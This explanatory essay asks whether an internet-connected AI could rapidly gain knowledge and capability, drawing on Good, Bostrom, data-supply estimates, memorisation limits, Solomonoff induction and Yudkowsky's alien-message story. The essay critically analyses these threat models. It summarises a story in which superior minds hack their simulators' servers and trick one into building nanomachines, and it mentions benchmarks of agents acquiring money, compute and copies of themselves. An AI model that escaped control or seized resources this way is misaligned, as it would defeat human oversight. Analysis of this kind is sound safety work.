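# Could a capable AI with internet access rapidly acquire knowledge and capability, and what would limit it?

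## The scenario and what it assumes

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence have long described a scenario in which a capable AI system connects to the internet, learns from what people have put there, and makes itself far more capable before anyone can respond. The idea comes mainly from two works. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design machines cleverer still. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed the argument as a rough formula. Writers after Good added the internet to the scenario, as a store of knowledge and a way to reach money, computers and people.

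The scenario often appears as a single event. It is a chain of steps, and a break at any one of them stops or slows the rest:

1. The system gets online, with some freedom to choose what it does there.
2. It reads a very large amount of text in a short time.
3. It learns from that text in a way that outlasts the reading.
4. It uses what it has learned to improve itself, and the improved version does the same again (recursive self-improvement).
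5. It gains money, computers and access to other people's systems.
6. All of this happens faster than people notice and respond.

### The systems and what they can gain

The systems at issue today are mostly language models, programs that take in and produce text. They process text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. A model's weights, the numbers set during training, store what it has learned. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict text drawn mostly from the web. Post-training then turns the model into a useful assistant or agent.

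After that, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model. New information goes into the context window, the limited amount of text the model can take into account at once, and disappears when the session ends unless other software has saved it. A model alone only produces text. An agent is a model that acts through tools over many steps, for example by searching the web or running code. The scaffold is the ordinary software that supplies the tools, the memory and the loop that feeds each result back to the model.

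Descriptions of the scenario tend to switch between three meanings of "more capable." Knowledge is what a system can state or look up. Capability is which tasks it can complete. Resources are the money, computers and access it can use. A system may state the rules of bookkeeping correctly but fail to close a small firm's books, and one that can do both may still have no login to the firm's bank.

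The distinction between knowledge and capability is old. Good estimated that a person can learn at most ten million statements in a lifetime, and noted that a machine of his day could already store that many. Machines therefore passed the human limit on storage before the internet existed, and no intelligence explosion followed. Good thought that the hard part was recall, and that the greatest mental achievements depend on more than memory. Fifty years later, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio similarly said that computers as smart as people but with quick access to far more knowledge would be very different from a superintelligence (quoted in Brundage, 2015, *Taking superintelligence seriously*).

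An AI can gain in five ways, which differ in what they change and in how long the change lasts.

| Way of gaining | What changes | How long the gain lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Training on text | The model's weights | As long as someone keeps the weights |
| Looking things up | The contents of the context window | Until the session ends, unless the scaffold saves them |
| Changing itself | Its own weights or scaffold | Until someone restores the old version |
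| Building other models | The weights of a different model | As long as that model exists; the builder itself is no more capable |
| Acquiring resources | Money, computers, access | Until the money runs out or a provider closes the account |

### Good's argument and Bostrom's formula

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. He called the result an "intelligence explosion", and added that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

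The argument gives no reason to expect the second machine in a day rather than a decade, or to expect it to be much better rather than slightly better. Good did guess, without deriving it from anything, that if engineers could build a machine with ordinary human abilities, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost.

Bostrom's formula is an attempt to supply the rate. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the relevant chapter, gives it as follows:

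rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that people or the system itself put into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how little the system improves for a given amount of effort.

How fast a system improves depends heavily on recalcitrance, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a system starts with an intelligence of 100 units, its optimisation power always equals its intelligence, and recalcitrance starts at 10. In the first month it gains 100 ÷ 10 = 10 units. If recalcitrance stays at 10, the system gains 110 ÷ 10 = 11 units in the second month and 12.1 in the third, and after two years it reaches about 985. If improvements instead get harder to find as the system gets smarter, so that recalcitrance is always a tenth of intelligence, it still gains 10 units in the first month, but it also gains 110 ÷ 11 =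 10 in the second and 10 in every month after that. After two years it reaches only 340.

*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) works out the general case behind this example. Constant recalcitrance gives exponential growth, while recalcitrance that rises in proportion to intelligence gives linear growth. At the end of the first month, an observer could not tell the two systems apart. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses more general mathematics to reach a related conclusion, that one cannot tell from the returns over a finite period whether a process will explode.

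The left-hand side of the formula is also a problem because, as Benthall points out, Bostrom gave no units for intelligence, and the choice of unit can change the answer. Ord illustrates this with chess. Elo ratings are the logarithm of a player's underlying strength, so the same history of chess programs can be a straight line in Elo and an exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. People can agree on plainer measures, such as tasks completed, hours taken and dollars spent.

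Bostrom's most important suggestion for the internet scenario is that recalcitrance might be very low at one particular moment. Human civilisation has already produced an enormous amount of material, which he called a content overhang, and a smart enough AI might read it quickly and become much more capable. A project could also grow by orders of magnitude by buying more hardware. Optimisation power would climb steeply after what he called the crossover, the point beyond which the system's own actions drive most of its further improvement.

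Grace gives an example of a real feedback loop that is far from crossover. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use. Its own staff search the web too, perhaps for 0.5% of their working hours, so the improvement saves them about 0.05% of their time, which is far too little to matter. Grace breaks Bostrom's argument into ten propositions and does not think the argument as a whole holds. The proposition she finds most open to dispute is that strong progress before the crossover will either become explosive by itself or show that the crossover is close.

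Benthall's main objection is that a system can improve only so far by its own efforts at prediction, a central skill. It can compute more accurately only until it reaches perfect accuracy, and faster only until it reaches the limit of its hardware. It could start from better assumptions, but it has no intelligent way to choose them without evidence. Any further improvement has to come from better data or better hardware, both of which lie outside the system. On this view, a program cut off from the outside world eventually stops improving, and how far a connected one can improve depends on the data and hardware it can reach.

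Benthall concludes that worry about an intelligence explosion is misplaced, but his analysis does not support so strong a conclusion. A ceiling matters only if it is near, and he does not show that it is. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, makes the same reply to arguments from the limits of prediction. Those limits are real, but they do not imply that humans are already close to them.

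### What has to be true

The chain needs at least six assumptions, and real or imagined cases exist that test each of them to some degree.

- The useful material is online and reachable. Some of it sits behind logins or is false, and some practical skill (tacit knowledge) nobody has ever fully written down. Ord counts this among the possible ceilings on an explosion: the available training data lack much that people cannot put into words. BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web, tests how much an agent can reach. Blocked, false and planted pages show what gets in its way.
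- Reading produces lasting learning. The ordinary pretraining of language models is the large-scale test. SEAL, a method by which a model writes training material for itself and updates its own weights, is a small-scale one. Eliezer Yudkowsky's story of an alien message pushes the assumption to its extreme by asking how much a very capable mind could work out from very little data.
- Learning produces the ability to act. PostTrainBench and Athanor test this where the task is to train another model. A trial of laboratory work and an automated laboratory test it where the task involves physical materials, as it does in the well-known version of the scenario where an AI sends its designs to mail-order laboratories.
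- More computing is available. RepliBench covers the skills an agent would need to obtain money and computers and to copy itself, and the Remote Labor Index covers paid freelance work. For an AI inside a company, the relevant evidence is what Anthropic has measured in its own research.
- Feedback from the world comes quickly. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code and then tests each new version on programming tasks, works under favourable conditions. Laboratory experiments do not.
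- Nobody cuts the connection. No benchmark tests this one squarely. Website owners who block automated visitors, and cloud providers who ask customers to prove who they are, offer partial evidence.

The scenario assumes that the system gets feedback on its attempts, which is easy to overlook because reading seems to need none. Sotala's review of research on human expertise found that practice builds skill only when people get clear, prompt feedback. Weather forecasters, who face the same kind of task every day and soon learn whether they were right, become good at it. Long experience does much less for intelligence analysts, who face a new problem each time and may never learn the answer. Sotala expects AI systems to depend on learned representations much as human experts do. If he is right, a system could read everything written about a field and still improve slowly in it, because the text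 contains other people's conclusions but no feedback on the system's own attempts.

### How fast is "rapidly"?

Bostrom classified the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence by how long it takes. A fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Most of the available evidence concerns much smaller gains, for which it is more useful to ask who would have time to respond. A gain that takes hours can be over before the engineer in charge next looks at a log. If it takes weeks, a company has time to investigate and shut the system down, but a legislature hardly has time to act. Over years, courts, regulators and safety researchers can all respond. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers change that is too fast for institutions even if individuals can keep up, so that the world would have to handle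 hard questions without time for extended deliberation or slow trial and error.

Speed is easier to test using what Ord's paper calls the generation time, which is how long one trip around a feedback loop takes. Designing a better scaffold can take seconds, designing a better pretraining run takes months, and developing a successor to the lithography machines that print advanced chips takes decades.

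The generation time determines what kind of explosion is possible. Ord retells an example that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose computer speeds double every two years, and AI systems running on those computers take over the work of doubling their speed. The first doubling takes two years. The AI systems then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after it six months, and so on. The intervals add up to four years, at which point speed becomes infinite in the model.

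Nobody literally expects infinite growth in finite time. Ord shows that it would require the time per trip around the improvement loop to shrink towards zero, and quickly enough. If each trip takes some minimum time, because it involves building a chip factory or training a model, no finite improvement per trip can produce that result. If each trip still multiplies capability by a fixed factor, growth becomes exponential, though it could be very steep. Ord also doubts that the shortest loops lead far. He expects that an agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold around an unchanged model would soon run out of improvements. If so, loops that take seconds would add little, and larger gains would have to come from slower loops.

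*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* dismisses a leap in capability within hours or days as absurd because scientific and engineering projects take longer. Sotala, however, finds it plausible that AI systems could become major or even dominant actors within days or weeks, because no one has established a meaningful lower bound on the time required. Neither argument is strong. The first judges what machines could do by how long human projects take, and the second relies on the lack of a known minimum time, which is not evidence that the process would be fast.

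### Outside a company and inside one

An AI working alone outside the company that built it has an internet connection and whatever it can earn, borrow or steal. It has to find computers to run on, and their owners may object. An AI working inside the company can use the company's chips, code, data and unreleased models, and the staff want the work to succeed. A commenter under Grace's summary pointed out in 2014 that this difference changes the argument, because the ability to earn or steal resources would transform a project run by "9 men in a basement" but add little to one with the funding of the Manhattan Project.

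The economist Robin Hanson's objection to Bostrom, which Brundage also reports, seems strongest against the lone system. Hanson thinks "intelligence" is a name for being good at many separate mental tasks, so there is no single place to improve it, and he sees no plausible way for one project to improve vastly faster than the rest of the world. His objection seems weaker against a leading company, which starts with a sizeable share of the world's AI research.

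Recent warnings are mostly about the company version. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* notes that only thousands of people now work on frontier AI research, and that copies of an AI running in parallel could add the equivalent of millions more, perhaps compressing years of progress into months or less. In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic urged governments to act on the same possibility, as Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close*. Bengio was among the doubters in 2015. There is some early evidence of acceleration. The evaluation group METR estimates that Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast as a year ago, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. The possibility is still disputed, and Naam (2026) makes the sceptical case in *Where's the "intelligence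 explosion"?*.

Evidence about one of these situations is a poor guide to the other. An agent that cannot rent a server under a false name may still speed up research at a company that gives it thousands of chips. A company that doubles its research pace with AI also relies on its own computers, staff and money, so its success is weak evidence of what the same model could do with only a web connection.

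## Reading the whole internet: how language models are trained

The content overhang is the part of Bostrom's argument that depends most on the internet. It assumes that an AI with roughly human understanding and a machine's reading speed gains access to a web it has not yet read.

In 2014 a commenter on *Superintelligence 6* raised an objection that has held up, asking why anyone would have a human-level system that reads very fast but has not already read most of the internet while learning to read. Developers use whatever easy source of improvement they can find, and a system does not need human-level intelligence to benefit from this one. Another commenter added that an overhang, such as a store of unread text, can be used only once, so even if it produces a jump in capability, it cannot produce the next one.

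The best reply in that discussion was that AI systems might gain the ability to use text suddenly. If weaker systems cannot read at all, all the existing text becomes useful once one of them can. But the commenter who offered this reply also recognized that it doesn't explain why the ability to read would arrive suddenly, and that the overhang cannot explain it either.

A separate objection, close to Sotala's point about feedback, is that an agent may learn less from the web than from its own experience, because the web describes a world in which that agent has never acted.

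### Pretraining uses up the overhang

In pretraining, a language model learns by predicting the next token in passages of text. At each point in a passage, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training software then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. The loss, or error, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. If that probability was one half, the loss is one bit, and if it was one eighth, the loss is three bits.

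The model's weights start out random, and it learns grammar, facts and how to follow an argument at the same time from the same text. By the time it can process text competently, it has already trained on part of the web.

Language models are trained on very large amounts of text. According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, pretraining provides most of a model's knowledge and takes most of the computing. Four of the six models trained on 22 trillion tokens. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, give 17 trillion for their largest model. The Chinese company DeepSeek gives "more than 32T" for V4-Pro, and The Decoder puts the figure at 33 trillion. A person who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day over sixty years would read about 3.5 billion tokens. V4-Pro's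 training text is more than 9,000 times that.

Over several generations, language models learned more about Hackergame, a hacking contest run by a student group at a Chinese university. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) describes asking new models, as they came out, what they knew about the contest. In May 2024 GPT-4o recognised it but invented the names of its challenges. In February 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real challenges from 2023. By April 2026 several models could list challenges from more than one year.

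Li's wider results also count against the idea that models suddenly become able to learn from what they read once they reach a certain size. He put 1,400 factual questions, from well-known to very obscure, to open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Scores rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the parameter count, with no threshold at which they jumped.

The critics were right about the order of events, then, but text has taught models far more than the objection about experience suggests. Developers do add experience after this training. In the post-training of the largest K2-Horizon model, copies of the model act in a software sandbox, use a search engine or talk to a simulated user, and a checking program scores the outcome. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, think models will probably have to learn in this general way, by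 interacting with the real world, to surpass human knowledge of it.

### How much text there is

Villalobos and his co-authors, most of them at the research organisation Epoch AI, estimated when developers would run out of public human-written text. Their original working paper forecast that high-quality text would run out in 2026 (Fortune, 2024). They changed the method and the forecast date in a 2024 revision.

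Villalobos and colleagues based their revised estimate on the size of Google's index, which they put at 250 billion pages. At 7,000 bytes of plain text a page and 4 bytes a token, that comes to about 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for uncertainty in each input, they arrived at 510 trillion, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Common Crawl, the free archive behind most open training sets, holds about 130 trillion. The whole internet, including closed platforms and private messages, holds perhaps 3,100 trillion.

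Much of the text on the web is poor or repetitive. Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers could use between 10% and 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, without hurting the model much. That is roughly 50 to 200 trillion tokens of the indexed web. Developers can also train on the same text more than once. After adjusting for both quality and repeated training, Villalobos and colleagues estimated the effective stock at around 300 trillion tokens.

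They estimated demand partly from past growth and partly from computing. Training takes about 6 FLOP for each parameter and each token. Earlier research had found that a given amount of computing goes furthest with about 20 tokens per parameter. If C is the computing in FLOP and D the number of tokens, then:

C = 6 × (D ÷ 20) × D, so D = √(20C ÷ 6)

A training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need about 400 trillion tokens, close to the effective stock of public human-written text. "Will We Run Out of Data?" projected that training sets would reach that size between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028, or a year or two earlier if developers used more text per parameter to get smaller, cheaper models.

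The text required grows with the square root of computing, so a hundredfold increase in computing calls for ten times as much text. That is still far more than people are writing. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) reports that pretraining compute grows fourfold a year and web text 3% a year. By the formula, that growth in compute doubles the text required every year. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) projects that the next generation of models will have only about a tenth of the text the formula calls for.

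Published training sets have grown more slowly than the forecast assumed. The largest held around 10 trillion tokens in 2024. At the historical growth rate of 2.4 times a year, they would have reached about 58 trillion in 2026, but DeepSeek's 33 trillion is little more than half of that. This gap is hard to interpret because some of the largest developers do not publish their figures.

Training can also continue after the fresh text runs out, by repeating the text already used. *q0* (2026) cites earlier work which found that up to about four passes over the same text are nearly as valuable as new text, and that the value of further passes falls. Kim and colleagues found that with too many passes a model overfits, meaning it learns the particular passages so closely that its predictions on new text get worse. They avoided this by penalising large weights much more strongly and averaging the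 predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that the standard method would need about five times as much text to match the result. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) develops the same two ideas and reports further gains.

Kim's main experiments used 200 million tokens, about a hundred-thousandth of a modern training set, and the claim that the gain persists at larger scales is an extrapolation. If it holds, some of the overhang remains in another form, because a better method could get more out of web text that earlier models were already trained on. But to get that gain, somebody has to run the training again, which takes a lot of computing power as well as an internet connection.

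### Synthetic text as a substitute

Developers also train on synthetic text, meaning text written by other models. About 10 trillion of the tokens behind K2-Horizon are synthetic, including worked mathematics, reasoning about code, and rewritten documents. The amount of text that models can write does not limit this practice. According to Villalobos and colleagues, OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year at that rate.

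Whether synthetic text can replace human text depends on how the developer makes it. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models, the largest with 3 billion parameters, to test two kinds of synthetic text. The first was web pages that a model had rephrased as clear prose or as questions and answers. The second was textbook chapters that a model had written from scratch around keywords from the web.

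At the larger data budgets, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds natural text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on natural text alone. Training only on rephrased text was no faster than training only on natural text, and training only on textbook chapters was clearly worse. Using a generator model much larger than 8 billion parameters did not reliably help.

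These results suggest that the benefit comes mostly from the form of the text. Rephrasing helps a model learn more from existing human writing, but it adds few new facts. It can also make discarded text usable. *RePro* (2025) notes that developers often discard a large part of the web text they collect because of its low quality, and proposes rewriting it for reuse. *It's All Training* (2026) pretrains a model of 600 million parameters on synthetic text alone. That model did better than the same design trained on web text, but it is very small, and synthetic text of this kind still starts from human sources such as Wikipedia.

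Mathematics, programming and games are different because software can check the answers. AlphaZero became a strong player of board games by playing against itself, and AlphaGeometry learned from synthetic attempts at geometry problems. A proof that passes a checker is new information even if no person wrote it. Villalobos and colleagues thought it unclear in 2024 whether this approach would carry over to fields where checking is harder. Where it works, the system needs computing power and a reliable checker, but hardly needs the internet.

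The main worry for a system that keeps training on its own writing is model collapse. When each model learns from the output of the one before, rare material drops out and the text becomes more uniform. Kang and colleagues found no sign of this with rephrased text, but some sign with mixtures that included textbook chapters. They tested only one round of training, which is an easier case than the many rounds that recursive self-improvement would involve.

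### What models have not read

Elon Musk has claimed that AI training has exhausted all human data, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has spoken of "peak data". OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* disputes this and notes that developers have built almost all language models from the public web, which leaves out a great deal of data.

- **Private writing.** Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook and messaging services such as WhatsApp each hold on the order of a quadrillion tokens (1,000 trillion). They doubt that it would help as much as its size suggests. The writing is often poor, several companies control it, and using it would violate the privacy of the people who wrote it. By their reckoning, even adding all of it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half.
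- **Company records.** Internal reports, designs, correspondence and accounts sit on private systems. Developers can buy some material of this sort, and DeepSeek says that it trains on licensed data as well as public data. No reliable estimate of the total seems to exist.
- **Video and other data.** The same paper puts the world's video at the equivalent of 1,350 trillion text tokens and its images at 300 trillion, and judges that neither is large enough to prevent a shortage. Scientific databases are far larger, but it is uncertain how much a language model would learn from, say, raw genome sequences.
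- **Public pages that crawlers never collected.** Some site owners block automated visitors, and some pages have no links leading to them.
- **Anything newer than the training data.** If the indexed web holds 510 trillion tokens and grows by 3% a year, a model whose training text is six months old has missed about 8 trillion.

An internet connection gives immediate access to the last of these but only to parts of the others. To get private writing and company records, the system needs permission, money or a break-in, so reading faster will not help.

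### Reading speed and storage

Suppose a system sets out to read 100 trillion tokens, which is within the range of usable text on the indexed web. One copy reading 10,000 tokens a second would take about 317 years. If 10,000 copies shared the work, they would finish in about 12 days. The same copies could read six months of new web text in less than a day.

The copies cost money to run, but they can split the reading almost perfectly because no copy has to wait for another. Combining what they have read is much harder, because without further training each copy can hold what it reads only in its own context window. In DeepSeek's V4 models, that window holds a million tokens. A copy reading 10,000 tokens a second fills it in 100 seconds and then has to drop some text to read more.

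If the system instead trains on everything it reads, the number of parameters it has limits how much it can memorize. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin et al., 2025) measured this limit by training models on random strings of tokens. Random strings have no patterns, so a model can predict them only by storing them, and the number of bits in each string is known exactly. As the dataset grew, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. *Physics of Language Models* (2024), which used invented facts, found about 2 bits per parameter.

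To compare this with the web, we can assume that a token is four characters long and that well-compressed text takes one bit per character. One bit per character is a rough figure for English, and neither paper establishes it for the web as a whole.

| | A trillion parameters, 100 trillion tokens | DeepSeek V4-Pro: 1.6 trillion parameters, 33 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed size of the text | 400 trillion bits | 132 trillion bits |
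| Storage at 3.6 bits per parameter | 3.6 trillion bits | 5.8 trillion bits |
| Share of the text that fits | 0.9% | 4.4% |
| Share at 2 bits per parameter | 0.5% | 2.4% |

A trillion-parameter model could hold roughly a hundredth of the compressed text. This estimate is loose because the models that Morris and colleagues trained on random strings had at most 20 million parameters, and it extrapolates from them to a model 50,000 times larger.

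The fraction also overstates the loss, because most of the bits in a text record its wording rather than facts. *Physics of Language Models* estimates that English Wikipedia and a collection of textbooks, totaling 20.5 billion words, contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. At one bit per character, the full text would take about eight times as many bits. By that estimate, a well-trained model with 7 billion parameters could hold all of that knowledge.

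A model may become more capable because it cannot memorise the wording of everything it reads and has to compress it. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorise until their capacity is full, then begin to learn general patterns that apply across many passages.

Even so, retention limits how much a model can learn from fast reading far more than speed does. Running more copies reduces the reading time proportionally, but it doesn't increase how much one set of weights can hold. Filling the weights also takes repetition. The figure of 2 bits per parameter comes from training in which each fact appeared 1,000 times, and many facts on the web appear only a few times. Li found that even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name both the subfield and one real piece of work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations.

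Better training methods do not seem to have raised this limit. Li cites work which found that the capability developers can get from a given number of parameters doubles about every three and a half months. He looked for a similar trend in factual recall across 100 open models with known release dates and found none distinguishable from zero. If he is right, small models can keep getting better at reasoning, but storing more obscure facts takes more parameters. The result comes from a single author and one set of questions.

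A system can avoid the problem by keeping the text outside its weights. At four bytes a token, 100 trillion tokens would take up about 400 terabytes, which would fit on a modest set of disks, and the live web already stores most of it for free. The system can then use a piece of information only if it finds the right page when a task requires it.

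## Working things out from very little data: Yudkowsky's alien message

Some of the information a system needs will not be on any page it can find, but this would matter much less if a good enough reasoner could work out the missing facts from the few it has. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known case that it could in a short story, *That Alien Message*, in May 2008.

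### The story

The people in the story have an average IQ of 140, and one in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night, stars across the galaxy begin to brighten or dim by a factor of 256, one each second, with the timing arranged so that the pattern is visible only to telescopes on Earth. The changes form a string of bits that falls into groups of 32. After 16,384 bits the message nearly repeats itself, which suggests a picture made of rows of 512 cells. The changes stop after a month and a half, when the message is 4,194,304 bits long, or half a megabyte.

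People spend the ten years before the next picture looking for simple rules that would predict or compress the message. They show some students only the first 32 rows and check how well the students' theories predict the other 224. Two theories survive. In one, the picture is a projection of objects in five-dimensional space, and in the other it encodes a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to a fixed rule. The second picture fits small movements of the objects and looks nothing like the next state of the automaton. The third shows how the movements change and forces a major revision. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as people expect.

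The senders turn out to be slow, not very bright beings who are simulating the human universe on a computer. Humanity persuades them to give it internet access, cracks their servers, and tricks one of them into mixing the contents of vials posted from a laboratory, which produces nanomachines. All of this takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans, who therefore think roughly 60 billion times faster. The humans stand for an AI and the aliens for us.

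Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his evidence very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps ranking it below Newton's theory. He adds that it might think of general relativity from the first frame if it could see a bent blade of grass.

The reasoners in the story reason well, but they also have a whole civilisation and ten years to spend on each half megabyte. The story therefore illustrates how much information a message can contain, and offers little guidance on how much work it would take to extract it. Even these reasoners read the aliens' physics papers as soon as they get online, and they learn a great deal from experiments the aliens had done.

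### The ideal reasoner

Yudkowsky accepts that the amount of data limits what can be inferred. On average, one new bit can rule out at most half of the probability on the remaining hypotheses, so twenty bits can single out one hypothesis in about a million. Suppose the laws of physics take a kilobyte, or 8,000 bits, to write down. An uncompressed colour frame from a small webcam, 640 by 480 pixels, contains about 7.4 million bits, so by that count a single frame could hold more than enough evidence to identify the laws. But a bit helps only if its value would tend to differ under different laws, and most of the bits in the frame record the lighting, the shape of this particular apple and camera noise.

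The ideal he has in mind is Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s, two decades before his model of computers that speed up their own development. It applies Bayesian inference, in which a reasoner starts with a probability for each hypothesis and revises it as data arrive, to every hypothesis that a computer could express:

1. Take every program that a general-purpose computer can run, and treat its output as a prediction of the data.
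2. Give a program of ℓ bits a starting weight of 2^(−ℓ), so that each extra bit halves the weight and simpler hypotheses count for more.
3. Discard each program when its output disagrees with the data.
4. Predict the next bit from the combined weight of the programs that remain.

If x is the data so far and M(x) is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x, then:

probability that the next bit is 1 = M(x followed by 1) ÷ M(x)

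A 10-bit program starts with 32 times the weight of a 15-bit program. If the two make the same predictions, the shorter one stays 32 times as probable no matter how much data arrives. If the shorter one makes a single wrong prediction, it is ruled out and the longer one becomes more probable.

If some program of n bits generates the data, the data never rule out that program, so M(x) never falls below 2^(−n). The predictor's total loss over the whole sequence, measured in bits as in the training of language models, is therefore at most n. Even if the data go on forever, the predictor can be badly wrong only a limited number of times.

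With very little data the guarantee is much weaker. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and Solomonoff's method does not specify which language to use. Translating a program from one language to another adds a fixed number of bits, which stops mattering once there is enough data but may still matter a great deal after three frames of an apple. For example, general relativity is a shorter program in a language that has curved space as a basic operation than in one built around flat space.

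### Why nobody can run it

No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly. Some programs run forever without printing anything more, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify them all. A computer could approximate M(x) by running more and more programs for longer and longer, and adding up the weights of those that match the data. The total would rise towards M(x), but nobody would know how close it was.

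No cleverer method can avoid the problem. Suppose a program could compute the predictions. Then a slightly longer program could run it and always print the bit to which it assigns a lower probability. The predictor would lose at least one bit at every step, forever, on a sequence generated by a fairly short program. That contradicts the guarantee, so the first program cannot exist.

A limited version, which tries only short programs and stops each one after a fixed time, is possible but would take far too much computation. There are about 10³⁰ strings of 100 bits, roughly the length of a dozen typed characters. A machine that tested 10¹⁸ of them a second would need 40,000 years, and each additional bit would double the time.

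This rules out exhaustive search, but scientists don't search exhaustively either. The physicists in the story look for symmetries and for parts of the message that vary independently, and they build on existing mathematics. Yudkowsky would like to say that not even a superintelligence will come close to the ideal, but he declines to set limits on what such a mind could do. The ideal therefore shows that more information is available in principle than people extract, but the story doesn't establish how much of it a physical machine could extract.

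### Many theories fit the same apple

A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in April 2023 with the essay *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* Titotal grants that the first few frames would teach a superintelligence a lot. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the markings near its centre shift further than those near its edge, and some vanish on one side while others appear on the other. From this, the superintelligence could infer that the apple is a solid, three-dimensional object. A third frame could show that the apple's speed is changing. Later frames add less and less because they mostly repeat the earlier ones.

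The frames give no sign that the apple falls because masses attract each other. In Newton's theory, the force between two masses is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

where G is about 6.7 × 10⁻¹¹ in metric units. For two apples of 0.1 kilograms half a metre apart, F is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. In ten seconds that force would move each apple about 1.3 billionths of a metre, a distance of perhaps a dozen atoms. (The acceleration given in the essay is about ten times too small, which makes no difference to the argument.) If one pixel covers a millimetre, the movement is several hundred thousand times too small to see, and a gentle breeze would push the apples billions of times harder. A video of two apples falling side by side therefore looks like evidence against Newton.

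Other explanations fit the video as well as Newton's does. The ground might exert the same pull on everything, the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or objects might accelerate unless something stops them. titotal points out that Newton's explanation, unlike these, requires an unseen body some 10²⁵ times as massive as anything in the picture.

Even a reasoner that guessed that the Earth exists could not tell how its pull varies with distance. Over a fall of one metre, an inverse-square law puts the apple about 50 billionths of a metre lower than a uniform pull would, and an inverse-cube law puts it about 80 billionths lower. These differences are too small for a webcam to detect.

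Philosophers of science call this the underdetermination of theories by data. In Bayesian terms:

new odds between two theories = old odds × (probability of the data under the first ÷ probability under the second)

When both theories give the data the same probability, the last term is 1 and the odds don't change. A better reasoner can calculate those probabilities more accurately, but cannot make them differ. General relativity is even harder to identify from a falling apple, because its predictions there differ from Newton's by far less than the predictions of these rival laws differ from one another. Astronomers distinguished the two theories using a slow drift in Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight near the sun by about a two-thousandth of a degree.

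The essay's two pictures, an apple and a field of grass, are a trick. Both are computer-generated, and neither program contained Newton's law of gravity or general relativity. A reasoner that deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about how they were made.

Yudkowsky and titotal disagree partly because they are discussing different claims. Titotal's essay argues against the claim that the superintelligence would give these theories a high probability, but acknowledges that Yudkowsky's passage could mean only that it would invent the equations. This weaker claim is fairly plausible. One of the rival explanations, the accelerating spaceship, even resembles Einstein's starting point, that someone in a closed room cannot tell gravity from acceleration. But a theory that is only one of many on a list has little practical use, since engineers who correct the clocks on navigation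 satellites, for example, need to know which theory of gravity is right.

### Starting from recorded science

Real AI systems don't have to infer gravity from so little data, as titotal admits. Language models have been trained on the work of Newton and Einstein, and on the measurements that ruled out competing theories. Those measurements include Henry Cavendish's, which needed purpose-built apparatus to detect the gravitational pull between two balls.

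This is a good answer for the internet scenario, but accepting it means giving up the story's original claim. Such a system knows physics because people gathered the evidence and wrote it down. Where nobody has done that, the limits apply again, and how much reasoning can help depends on how closely the missing fact is connected to facts the system has.

However intelligent a system is, its chance of guessing a randomly generated 128-bit encryption key at the first attempt is 1 in 2¹²⁸ if nothing it has seen is correlated with the key. Yudkowsky accepts that a bit carries no information about something it isn't correlated with. To get past the encryption, the system would have to gain access to wherever the key is stored or exploit a flaw that makes the key unnecessary. A company's unpublished sales figures are easier to estimate, because job adverts, shipping records and customer reviews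 all narrow the range. A better reasoner could narrow it further than a person would.

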